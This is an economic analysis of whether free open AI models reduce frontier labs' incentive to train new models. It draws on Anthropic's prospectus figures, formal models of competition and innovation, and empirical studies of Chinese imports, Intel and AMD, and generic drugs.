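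Anthropic's cash position supports the same reading. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held about $132 billion at the end of September. Anthropic has therefore spent only about $9 billion more cash than its business brought in, including its spending on all its models so far. Cash figures leave out the shares it gives to employees, which are also a cost to investors.

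However, models less than six months old earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to a disclosure highlighted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. Ordinary software companies can sell a product for years after developing it, so their gross margins are a better guide to lasting profit than Anthropic's is. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's first-half margin would fall to about 55% if half of its R&D were counted as a cost of sales, and to roughly 25% if all of it were. The 80% figure is consistent with Ball's remark about the first few months but doesn't prove it. Customers may have moved to the new models because they were better, without open rivals having made the old ones unprofitable.

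### The third quarter

If cheap open models were going to stop Anthropic from recovering its costs, the damage should have started to appear in the third quarter of 2026. K3 came out in July, and by September open models accounted for most of the tokens on the large marketplaces. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

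The company's explanation has little to do with prices. It had bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, because customers wanted more than it could supply. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Without those charges it would have made an operating profit. Its adjusted margin, which also leaves out employees' shares, fell from 19% to 15%. (Reports in October had put it at 11%, on revenue of $16.8 billion.)

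Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some customers also objected to how Fable retains data. He mentions claims that business slows in summer. Open models may have slowed growth too, but the accounts don't separate the causes.

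Anthropic lowered prices with Opus 5.5, released in September. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said the model cut the cost per task by about 40% from Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If so, customers paid much less per task and Anthropic still kept as much of each dollar they spent.

The prospectus gives more reason to worry about the future. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A year of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion. Anthropic has the cash to cover a shortfall for a while, but it has effectively bought capacity for customers it doesn't have yet. If open models held its revenue flat, it would still owe the full amount. Recovering the cost of a single training run would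 then matter less than recovering the cost of years of computing contracts.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for a listing and has postponed the share sale until 2027. Its annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion in earlier reports, according to Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*. He warns that such figures are one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and that the labs count revenue differently. The figures also exclude costs. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its 2026 models are recovering their costs better than GPT-5 did, or whether Anthropic is the exception.

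### How labs defend their returns

A lab that can't count on a long lead has several ways to protect its profits from an open rival. They only have to work until the lab has recovered the $10 billion it spent on training, because a collapse in prices after that won't make the model a loss. But the lab has to recover its costs again with every new model.

Labs increasingly sell applications, such as coding tools and office assistants, instead of only access to a model. A company that has organised its work around an application has more to change if it switches to another provider. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that in the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

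Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will hold customers for long. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but a company has no similar tie to a language model and can change suppliers by editing a configuration file. The one exception they allow is coding tools, which might improve with use as Google's search engine did. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches gave it better results, which attracted more searches. But business customers usually keep their own data and forbid the labs to train on it.

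An application can also take business away from the lab that supplies its model. Google's new Gemini agent, for example, chooses a model for each job based on quality and cost, currently from Gemini and Claude. Patience thinks whoever chooses the model owns the relationship with the customer. If a lab owns the application, that relationship could restore its profits more durably than a few months' lead could. But customers would then be paying for the application, and the lab could earn about as much by running a cheaper model inside it. The lab's finances would improve, but not because its latest training run had paid for itself.

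An enterprise customer who agrees to a fixed price for a year can't switch when an open model arrives in month four. Suppose half of the customers in the invented example sign such contracts. After the fourth month, the lab earns $0.9 billion a month instead of $0.3 billion, and payback takes 8.4 months instead of 17.3, which is soon enough for the lab to recover this model's training cost. But when the contracts end, the customers can ask for the new market price, so contracts only postpone the loss unless the lab has something better to sell by then. Customers who expect cheap models may also refuse to sign, or insist on a clause that lowers the price.

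Anthropic has little of this protection. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Pay-per-use has worked in its favour so far. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, so existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. But these customers could also cut their use quickly, and the company warns investors that large ones might.

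A lab could recover its training costs sooner by limiting distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) describes a pattern in which American labs release leading models, Chinese companies allegedly distil them, and anyone can then download the result. A lab can try to find and block accounts that collect outputs on a large scale. If that lengthened the lag before open models catch up from four months to six, the payback period in the example would fall from 17.3 months to 9.3, a bigger gain than most price rises could bring.

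It is uncertain how long a lab can delay open competitors this way. Open developers do their own research, and they can distil whichever closed model is easiest to reach, so one lab's precautions do little if another lab is careless. Governments, by contrast, can act against all distillers at once. Distillers are also paying customers, so some of Anthropic's reported revenue may come from developers preparing its next competitor. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from distillers. Blocking these customers would lower a lab's revenue now but lengthen its lead later.

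A lab could avoid distillation by never selling access to its best model, since outsiders need to query a model to distil it. Its lead might then last much longer. Semafor suggests that labs might instead use such models to build their own software businesses, eventually becoming something like holding companies.

In the example, those businesses would need to earn $1.5 billion a month more than they would have with a model anyone could buy, just to replace the sales the lab gave up. Building them would take time, during which the lab would earn nothing on its $10 billion. If another closed lab sold an equally good model, the new businesses' competitors could use it, and open developers could distil it. Withholding works best for a lab that is well ahead of every rival, but that lab could also charge the most for access.

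Labs already use their models heavily for their own work. Financial Express reports that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If internal use made each new model much cheaper to develop, labs would recover their costs sooner, even at lower prices. But a cheaper method would help a lab only until its rivals had it too, and labs might spend the savings on larger training runs.

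Withholding models also conflicts with the computing contracts the labs have signed. In the same June essay, Ball pointed out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies a government might approve. The data centres now under construction are planned for customers almost everywhere. A lab that kept its best model to itself would have even fewer customers but owe just as much for computing.

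## How a free rival changes the incentive to train the next model

The decision to train a new model depends on whether it will add more revenue than it costs, because the money spent on the present model is already gone. A lab that is losing money may therefore still have good reason to train the next model, while a profitable lab may have none. Premise 2 is about whether a lab's total revenue covers its costs, but how fast the frontier advances depends more directly on what one more upgrade adds. A free rival can sharply cut a lab's total revenue without changing the gain from upgrading.

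### jessicata's model

The small formal model in jessicata's LessWrong post shows how this can happen. Let f(x) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x, and a single lab sells a closed model that cost more, y. All n customers are alike and can use the open model for nothing, so the most the lab can charge is the difference between the two, f(y) − f(x). The post ignores the cost of inference. Over m days the lab's revenue is:

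n × m × (f(y) − f(x))

A better open model raises f(x) and lowers this revenue. If the lab spends a larger amount, z, on an upgrade, it earns n × m × (f(z) − f(x)) instead. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the gain from upgrading:

n × m × (f(z) − f(y))

The open model lowers the lab's earnings by the same amount whether or not the lab upgrades, so it does not affect the decision to upgrade.

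Suppose there are 10 million customers and the period is 300 days. The open model is worth $4 a day to each customer, the lab's present model $10 and the upgrade $16. The lab can charge $6 a day for the present model and earn $18 billion, or charge $12 a day for the upgrade and earn $36 billion, which is $18 billion more. If the open model were worth $7 a day, the lab would earn $9 billion from the present model or $27 billion from the upgrade, so upgrading would still add $18 billion.

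The result changes once the open model overtakes the lab's present one. Suppose the open model improves after day 100 and becomes worth $12 a day to each customer. The present model then earns $6 a day per customer for 100 days, or $6 billion in total, and nothing afterwards, because customers can get something better for free. The upgrade sells for $12 a day for 100 days and $4 a day for the other 200, which comes to $20 billion. Upgrading therefore adds $14 billion, so a $16 billion training run no longer pays for itself.

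| Open model's daily value after day 100 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (no change) | $18 billion | $36 billion | $18 billion |
| $7 | $12 billion | $30 billion | $18 billion |
| $10 | $6 billion | $24 billion | $18 billion |
| $12 | $6 billion | $20 billion | $14 billion |
| $14 | $6 billion | $16 billion | $10 billion |
| $16 | $6 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |

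Up to $10, the open model's progress costs the lab up to $12 billion of revenue but doesn't change its incentive to upgrade. Beyond $10, the present model earns nothing after day 100, but further progress by the open model still reduces the upgrade's revenue, so the gain from upgrading shrinks.

The two questions can have opposite answers. In the $10 row, suppose the present model cost $10 billion to develop. It earns only $6 billion, so premise 2 is true of that model and the lab has lost $4 billion. But a $16 billion upgrade would add $18 billion and reduce the loss to $2 billion, so the lab should still build it. In the $12 row, a lab that upgrades earns $20 billion on a $16 billion run, but it would have made $2 billion more by keeping its old model.

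A newcomer has no existing model to sell, so its gain from training is the new model's entire revenue, which falls whenever the open model improves. When the open model's value rises from $4 to $10, an established lab's incentive is unchanged, but the newcomer's drops from $36 billion to $24 billion. This fits what Sam Altman told OpenAI's board in 2022, that a free model would make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

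In this economic model, the best size for a training run also depends on whether the open model catches up with the upgrade. If the upgrade stays ahead for all 300 days, making it worth another $1 a day to customers adds $3 billion, however good the open model is. If the open model also overtakes the upgrade after day 100, the same improvement adds only $1 billion. A trailing open model therefore gives a lab no reason to build a smaller upgrade than it otherwise would, though the lab may have reason not to build one at all. An open model that catches up within the period makes spending more on the upgrade much less worthwhile.

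### How much depends on the simplifications

jessicata assumed identical customers to keep the algebra simple, but the main result survives without that assumption. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe customers who differ in how much they will pay for each unit of quality. Suppose that amount is spread evenly between nothing and $1 a day, that the open model is free, and that quality is 4 for the open model, 10 for the lab's present model and 16 for the upgrade. The lab does best by charging $3 for the present model or $6 for the upgrade, and half the customers buy in either case. Averaged over all customers, upgrading raises revenue from $1.50 a day to $3. If the open model's quality rises to 7, the lab's best prices fall to $1.50 and $4.50, half the customers still buy, and the gain is still $1.50.

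The gain can also come from a small part of the market. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a future in which frontier models resemble luxury cars and a minority of buyers pays for their development. In the example, 2 million customers who each value the new model at $30 a day more than the present one would add the same $18 billion as 10 million who value it at $6 a day more.

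The assumption of a single closed lab matters because an open model affects that lab's incentive only when it is the customer's best alternative. If another closed lab offers a model worth $9 at close to the cost of running it, the first lab can charge only $1 for its $10 model, whether the open model is worth $4 or $7. Closed rivals can also weaken the incentive to improve. *Power Couple?* (2026), which is mainly about renewable energy, includes a version with two AI developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. In that version, competition between the developers lowers the return to further capability.

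Nobody knows the shape of f, the function that turns training cost into value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether frontier models will pull away from those that developers can train on a small fixed budget, and finds that the answer depends on the measure. On validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, the gap shrinks. On other measures, the frontier's lead grows forever. If customers' willingness to pay follows the same pattern as validation loss, each upgrade will add less value than the last even without an open rival, and a cheap open model will soon be nearly as good.

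jessicata also takes the open model's progress as given, whereas distillation makes it depend partly on what the lab releases. Suppose open developers can reach $8 after day 100 by distilling the lab's present model, but $12 if they can distil the upgrade. Without the upgrade, the lab earns $6 a day for 100 days and $2 a day for the next 200, or $10 billion. With it, the lab earns $20 billion as before. Upgrading adds only $10 billion, instead of the $14 billion it would add if the open model were going to reach $12 anyway. Sen and his co-authors don't examine this choice, because they hold the incumbent's original quality fixed.

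### When a better open model encourages an upgrade

Changing one assumption reverses jessicata's result. Suppose the upgrade is worth $22 a day to customers and sells for $8 whatever the open model does, perhaps because customers' budgets stop there. It earns $24 billion over the 300 days. If the free open model's value stays at $4 a day, the present model earns $18 billion, so upgrading adds $6 billion. If the open model's value rises to $12 after day 100, the present model earns $6 billion, so upgrading adds $18 billion. Customers still buy the upgrade because getting $22 of value for $8 leaves them better off than getting $12 of value for free. A $16 billion training run is therefore worthwhile only if the open model improves.

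Economists call this the escape-competition effect, in which the lab upgrades to get away from a rival that has ruined its existing business. The fixed price of $8 produces the effect here, because the open model eliminates what the lab would earn without upgrading but doesn't reduce what it would earn by upgrading. Under jessicata's pricing rule, the lab would charge $18 for the same upgrade before the open model improved and $10 afterward, and the gain from upgrading would fall from $36 billion to $32 billion.

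The gain from upgrading rises whenever the open model's advance reduces revenue from the present model more than revenue from the upgrade, even if the price isn't completely fixed. In the original example, the present model's price fell by $6 a day and the upgrade's by $8. If the upgrade's price had fallen by only $5, because customers wanted it for work that the open model still couldn't do, upgrading would have added $20 billion instead of $14 billion.

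The same assumption affects how urgently a lab wants the upgrade. At the fixed price of $8, upgrading from the present model is worth $20 million a day before the open model improves and $80 million a day after. Under jessicata's pricing in the original example, it is worth $60 million a day before and $40 million a day after. A free rival can therefore make a lab hurry or give it a reason to wait, depending on how far the price of the lab's newest model falls.

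Recent prices don't settle which case is closer to reality. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest tier by a much larger percentage than that of its flagship, but the gain depends on the size of the cut in dollars, and 20% off an expensive model can be a larger cut than 80% off a cheap one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the competitive pressure mainly on the model itself, which is one part of a larger bundle of services. A lab that sells the whole bundle may not have to lower its flagship's price by the full value of the open model's improvement.

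### Arrow, Aghion and the profit a lab already has

The initial gain in the reversed example is only $6 billion because $18 billion of the upgrade's $24 billion in earnings replaces sales of the old model. Economists call this the replacement effect, after a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow. A monopolist that innovates partly replaces its existing profits, so it has less to gain than a newcomer, which would gain the full $24 billion here. By making the old model worthless, the open rival moves the established lab closer to the newcomer's position.

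*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) builds a theory around this difference between a firm's profits before and after it innovates. In the model, two firms share each industry. When one is a technological step ahead, it takes all the profit. When they are level, each firm's profit depends on how hard they compete, ranging from zero under full competition to half the leader's profit if they collude.

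Suppose a leader would earn $10 billion and level firms earn $4 billion each, so getting ahead is worth $6 billion. If fiercer competition between level firms cuts their profits to $1 billion each, getting ahead is worth $9 billion, and both firms do more research. A firm that has fallen behind earns nothing, and catching up would now bring it $1 billion instead of $4 billion, so it does less research. Aghion and his co-authors call this second response the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Which effect dominates depends on how often firms are level, and the theory can produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls, a pattern that studies of other industries have tested.

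In the theory, fiercer competition reduces the profits of level firms but not the leader's, which is the same assumption as the fixed price of $8. A free model a few months behind the frontier will usually reduce both, so applying the theory to open models takes some care. If an open model cuts the profit of level labs from $4 billion to $1 billion and the leader's from $10 billion to $8 billion, the value of getting ahead rises from $6 billion to $7 billion. If it cuts the leader's profit to $5 billion instead, the value of getting ahead falls to $4 billion.

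The theory is also of little use for understanding a lab that is already in front. Aghion and colleagues assume that when a leader innovates, the follower automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology. The leader can't increase its advantage, so in their model it does no research. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep improving their models when they lead. The escape-competition effect better describes competition between closed labs that are roughly level, where an open model lowers what each of them earns until one pulls ahead.

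In the theory, easier copying reduces a level firm's research effort because a lead won't last as long. That effort is √(h² + 2g) − h, where g is the extra profit from getting ahead and h is the rate at which a follower catches up without doing any research. With g at 0.08 and no free copying, effort is 0.4. If h rises to 0.3, effort halves to 0.2. Moving from full collusion to full competition can at most double g, which would bring effort back to only about 0.34. If open releases and distillation make it much easier for a lagging lab to catch up, the weaker reward for leading could outweigh the desire to escape competition.

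### Objections from jessicata's readers

Readers of the post raised motives other than profit. One imagined Alice, who has the best open model and would like AI progress to slow down, but also wants to keep her position for prestige or future market share. When Bob releases a great open model, Alice releases her next one sooner. This reasonably describes competition among open developers, and Moonshot's turn to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 resembles it. It is less relevant to whether a closed lab will pay for a much larger training run.

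Another reader described a lab that would rather not advance the frontier as fast as possible. It holds back while its present model is profitable, races when open models threaten its revenue, and goes bankrupt when they catch up. In the discussion that followed, both sides agreed that a steady reluctance to advance wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would only scale down the value of being ahead. The pattern requires an abrupt change at some point.

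The need to stay in business could push the lab to build the upgrade. Suppose the lab must clear $10 billion to survive and can build the original $16-a-day upgrade for $8 billion. With the open model at $4, the lab's present model earns $18 billion, so it can survive without the upgrade. When the open model reaches $12 after day 100, the present model earns only $6 billion. The upgrade would leave $12 billion after its cost, so the lab has to build it to survive. If the upgrade costs $16 billion, it leaves only $4 billion, and the lab fails whether or not it builds the upgrade. In an older theory by the economist Oliver Hart, which Aghion and colleagues summarise, managers mainly want to keep their firm alive and work harder when competition threatens it. Later work found that this effect disappears if managers care enough about money.

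Several readers thought that publishing a strong model makes the next one easier to build, since other developers can learn from its design and more people gain experience with advanced systems. jessicata had left this out and listed it as something to add. It could reverse the decision in the main example. If lessons from open models cut the cost of the upgrade from $16 billion to $13 billion, the upgrade pays again even though it adds only $14 billion. (A government that cares more about catching up than about revenue might respond more strongly still.)

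*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers some evidence that open releases stimulate research. After Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, language-model researchers increased their contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub by 40% to 140% compared with people who worked on other software, depending on the method and period. Habibi warns that contributions are only a proxy for research and that the data don't support strong causal claims. The increase in public code came mainly from academics, so it's unclear how much of it reached the frontier labs.

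One reader argued that low expected profits would take a long time to slow training, because successful founders tend to believe strongly in their own chances and open competitors would push them to stay ahead. In the example, a founder who expects the open model to reach only $10 thinks upgrading will add $18 billion and starts the $16 billion run. If the open model reaches $12, the run loses $2 billion compared with doing nothing. Such overconfidence delays the slowdown but doesn't reverse it, and only for as long as the founder can persuade someone else to fund the training.

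### Whether open models bring in new customers

jessicata keeps the number of customers fixed. The writer Rohit Krishnan instead considers demand and suggests that open models may expand the market. A company might build its first AI product on a free model, find that it works, and later pay for something better. One of jessicata's readers had a similar thought, that software built around open models could be switched to closed ones when this became worthwhile.

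In the example, the lab needs 2.5 million new customers, a quarter of its original number, for the gain from upgrading to match the cost of the run. After day 100, the open model is worth $12 a day and the upgrade sells for $4 a day, so a new customer who buys the upgrade for the remaining 200 days pays $800. All of that money counts toward the gain, because none of these customers would have bought the old model when a better one was free. The 2.5 million customers add $2 billion, which raises the gain from $14 billion to the $16 billion cost of the run. With 5 million, the gain is back to $18 billion.

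Those figures depend heavily on how good the open model is. If its value reaches $15, the upgrade sells for only $1 a day after day 100, and upgrading adds $8 billion from existing customers. Each new customer brings in $200, so the lab would need 40 million of them, four times its original market, to cover the rest of the $16 billion training run. As a free model improves, it attracts more people to AI but gives each of them less reason to pay for a better model. The objection is strongest when open models are good enough to get companies started with AI but still clearly worse than frontier models.

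Closed labs gain from new users only if those users become customers, and some will stay with the free model for good. The marketplace figures show that people use open models, but not how many later pay for a closed one. Total spending on closed models would also have to grow faster than it would have without open ones, and nobody can directly observe how fast that would have been.

### What formal models of openness leave open

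Most recent theoretical papers on open models are about decisions other than whether to train the next model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer responds to legal definitions of open source. Its game begins after the developer has invested in its model, so it can't show whether an open rival would have discouraged that investment.

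*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the quality of the basic models fixed, but its theory includes a form of customer loyalty relevant to upgrades. A company that builds products on one family of models learns to adapt that family cheaply, so it may stay when a rival appears. A developer may set a low fee at first to encourage this learning.

Adding such loyalty to jessicata's example restores the incentive. Suppose customers would pay $2 a day to avoid switching to the open model, whether they use the lab's old model or its new one. Once the open model is worth $12 a day, the lab can sell the upgrade for $6 a day instead of $4. The old model is worth $10, plus $2 for avoiding the switch, so it matches the free one and still earns nothing. Before day 100 the lab can charge $2 more for either model, which doesn't affect the choice between them.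 Upgrading adds $18 billion again. The loyalty has to carry over to the new model, though. If customers have to relearn everything to upgrade, they have a natural opportunity to leave.

Whether open developers will keep catching up depends on why they publish their models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) fits a model of that decision to data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half its short-term costs. In their account, developers publish anyway because other people's work with their models helps them improve the next generation and win more users later. If that is right, a lab can't assume that its open rivals will give up because they earn little now. But Jamison and Yu call the estimates preliminary, and they infer the long-term benefit partly by assuming that developers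 choose sensibly.

Habibi's theory is a closer match. In it, a firm looks at the quality of the existing open model before deciding whether to develop its own. A firm's size is the share of AI applications it owns. Both small and large firms may find development worthwhile when the open model is modest, but only larger firms are likely to when it is good. A small firm has to earn its money back mostly by selling access, and customers pay only for the improvement over the free model. A large firm can also use the improvement in its own products. Suppose the upgrade in the main example would raise profits from a firm's other products by $3 billion. Adding the $14 billion from customers gives $17 billion, enough to justify the $16 billion run that a lab with no other products would cancel.

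Open models could therefore leave frontier development to fewer and larger companies without stopping it. Habibi's theory doesn't establish how much more slowly those companies would develop new models. It covers a single firm facing an open alternative, and its main purpose is to explain when that firm would publish its own model. It also predicts that a firm well ahead of open models may want to make the open ecosystem less efficient, which is relevant to the suspicious reactions to Dean Ball's post.

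Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does model speed, but leaves out customers. Labs compete for a prize that is more likely to go to the lab that arrives first, while a catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy the prize for all of them. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, they would also take 69 months, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the added risk from its own research.

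Gan takes the 18 months as an input and sets the strength of the competition so that labs choose to race at that speed. The slowdown also requires far more openness than Moonshot or DeepSeek provides. Gan notes that real releases come late and that labs keep some research private. A free model that trails by several months still lets the leading labs compete for first place, so in this theory it removes little of their reason to hurry. It might reduce the revenue that funds the race, but the labs in Gan's theory don't need revenue. They compete for what they expect to win at the end, as real labs may if they are mainly betting on AGI.

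## What statistical studies of other industries show

In theory, a cheap rival can make a company do more research or less, depending on whether the rival takes more profit from the company's old product or its new one. Economists have measured which happened in industries with a longer record than AI's. Their main difficulty is that cause can run both ways. A company whose research goes badly is left with old products that rivals can easily undercut, so weak research and cheap competition tend to appear together even where the competition didn't reduce research. Good studies therefore use competition that arose for an outside reason, such as a change in trade rules or patent law.

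### Cheap imports from China

From the early 1990s, Chinese factories took a growing share of many American markets. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues matched US patents to the listed companies that owned them and compared industries with large and small increases in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. American demand could also have increased imports, so they used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China.

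When Chinese imports rose by an amount equal to 1% of an industry's initial US market, companies in that industry spent about 0.95% less on R&D than they otherwise would have. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.7%. R&D at these companies grew by about 51% on average in each eight-year period, so many of them probably slowed the growth of their research rather than cutting it.

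Exposed companies' worldwide sales and employment also fell by about 0.8% for each point of import growth, and their stock market value fell by about 1.65%. Their patents declined roughly in proportion, so their research seems to have shrunk along with the rest of the business rather than being singled out for cuts. Universities and government bodies, which had no sales to lose, did not reduce their patenting in the same technologies.

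Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Europe. They followed companies in twelve countries from 1996 to 2007 and used the removal of import quotas on particular products after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 to measure the effect of Chinese competition. They found that innovation rose inside the companies most exposed to this competition, even though it reduced profits, prices and employment. Jobs also moved toward more technologically advanced companies. They estimated that these two changes together accounted for about 15% of Europe's technological upgrading in those years, about half from each.

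They attribute this to "trapped factors", such as skilled staff and equipment, that companies can't easily dismiss or sell. While the old product earns money, moving these people to research means losing sales. Once imports have ruined the old product's sales, the company has little left to lose, so research costs it less. Imports from other developed countries had no such effect.

The patent evidence for this is now in doubt. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found several coding errors in an important check on the study's patent results. After they corrected the errors, the check no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

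The American finding looks more solid. Autor and colleagues got similar results using other sources of variation, including the kind of quota removal that Bloom and his co-authors studied. They suggest that both findings could still be right, because the gap between an industry's best and worst companies tends to be larger in the United States than in Europe, and in Aghion and colleagues' theory, competition discourages companies that have fallen behind. The decline in the American data was concentrated among companies that were initially less profitable, which fits this explanation but is only suggestive evidence about Europe.

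### Competition between companies at the front

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on British data covering 311 companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by an industry's average profit margin after allowing for the cost of capital. Successful research can raise margins, so they also used policy changes that affected industries at different times, including the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the UK competition authority.

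Patenting followed an inverted U, peaking in industries with margins of about 5%, close to the middle of the sample. The study's preferred estimates imply that an industry with a 10% margin would produce around 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin around 44% fewer. With R&D spending in place of patents, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant. British companies didn't have to report R&D before 1990, so that sample was much smaller.

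An AI lab is hard to place on this curve. Anthropic's operating margin was about 8% in the second quarter of 2026 and about −3% in the third, which would put it on opposite sides of the British peak. But much of that change came from costs that had little to do with competition. A low margin also counts the same in the British measure whether it comes from an equally inventive rival or a cheap imitator.

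In the British data, the curve relating competition to innovation was higher and steeper in industries whose companies had similar levels of technology, as the theory predicts. The gap between the most productive company and the rest was also wider where competition was greater. If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI and Anthropic might respond to a free model by trying harder to get ahead of each other, while labs that are already behind might fall further behind.

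*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies Intel and AMD, which together made about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Nobody has observed the market without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a model in which the companies choose prices and research budgets, and customers decide when to replace their computers. They adjusted it until it reproduced average prices, sales and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004, then ran it again without AMD.

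Goettler and Gordon estimate that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster without competition from AMD. Processors don't wear out, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements, so even a monopolist has to make something clearly better than the computers people already own. Intel would also have charged about 50% more, and so earned more from each upgrade. When they simulated replacing AMD with a company as capable as Intel, the frontier advanced about 16% more slowly than in the actual market, because competition between the two firms reduced the return on their research.

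The industry spent $1,672 million a quarter on research with Intel alone and $830 million with AMD present. Competition therefore halved research spending but slowed innovation by only about 4%. One reason is that two companies at the same level have two chances to make the next advance. Another is that, in the model, the lagging company can improve more easily because it can learn from the leader.

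But easy learning also makes a lead less valuable. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations with two equal companies, progress at first sped up as they made it harder to learn from the leader. When learning was 40% as strong as they had estimated, the two companies innovated about 11% faster than a monopolist. With no learning at all, the company that fell behind eventually stopped trying, the leader put in less effort, and progress slowed sharply.

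The 4.2% figure applies only to the processor market. Goettler and Gordon found that competition would increase innovation if customers cared a lot about quality and little about price, or if enough of them were buying their first computer. First-time buyers have no older computer to replace, so a monopolist can sell to them without improving its processors.

### Medicines

Medicines are the closest parallel to AI models because they are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. One disputed estimate puts the cost of developing a drug at almost $2.6 billion. Once a drug's legal protection ends, other companies can sell generic versions without repeating the research, as long as they show that the generics are equivalent to the original.

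Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, measured how drug companies in the United States responded to generic competition between 1998 and 2010. For each company and field of medicine, such as beta blockers or cholesterol drugs, they counted the new compounds entering laboratory testing or the first human trials. They compared this count with generics' share of the combined sales of generics and the company's own brands. When that share rose by 10%, for example from 50% to 55%, the company started about 6.7% fewer compounds in that field the following year.

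A company with poor researchers would also face more generics, since it would have few new drugs to replace those whose patents had expired. Branstetter and colleagues therefore looked at legal challenges to patents that were still in force. US law gives a successful challenger six months in which only it and the original brand can sell the drug. Such challenges rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010 because of changes in court rulings and regulation, which had little to do with any one company's research. Estimates based on these challenges put the decline at between 3% and 14%.

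The decline was still 6% for compounds that would have been the first of their kind, so companies were giving up more than minor variations on existing drugs. But companies with a strong record in a field cut back less, and drugs already in later trials were much less affected. By that stage, companies have spent heavily and have evidence that the drug works, so they usually carry on.

The total number of compounds in early development rose during the period, so these results don't mean that drug companies did less research overall. Even within a field, a 10% increase in generic competition reduced the number of new compounds from all companies by only about 1.1%, an estimate that was barely statistically significant. The two figures are based on somewhat different measures of generic competition, but they suggest that other companies replaced much of the research that any one company dropped.

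Branstetter and colleagues also found that companies facing more generics shifted their research from chemical drugs toward biologics, which are large molecules usually produced in living cells. Until 2010, US law gave makers of generics no simplified way to sell copies of biologics. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) studied a related influence, market size. Branstetter and colleagues cite that study among several showing that drug companies direct research toward fields where they expect more sales.

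These studies compare more exposed fields or companies with less exposed ones, so they can easily make research that moved look like research that was lost. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research in each of two fields, and generics enter the first. If it moves $10 million to the second field, the budgets become $90 million and $110 million, a difference of $20 million. If it instead cuts the first budget to $80 million and leaves the second alone, the difference is also $20 million, but total research spending has fallen by a tenth. The American import study has this problem too. Autor and colleagues mention evidence from other research that R&D moved toward more productive companies during the same period, so total R&D may have fallen by less than the losses at exposed companies suggest.

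Branstetter and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of low prices from the effect of patients already having good treatments. Another drug is less useful in a field that already has many generics, so moving research elsewhere may be good for patients. The same problem arises in AI, where a free model that handles routine legal work well reduces both what a lab can charge for such work and the value of doing it slightly better.

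### What carries over to AI

A new drug in the United States has at least five years of protection from generics, and patents often extend this. So when generics discourage a company from developing a new cholesterol drug, they are copies of older cholesterol drugs, and the new drug would still have years without copies of its own. An AI lab has no such protected period, and open models usually match its releases within months. The same amount of cheap competition should therefore discourage a lab more than it discouraged drug companies.

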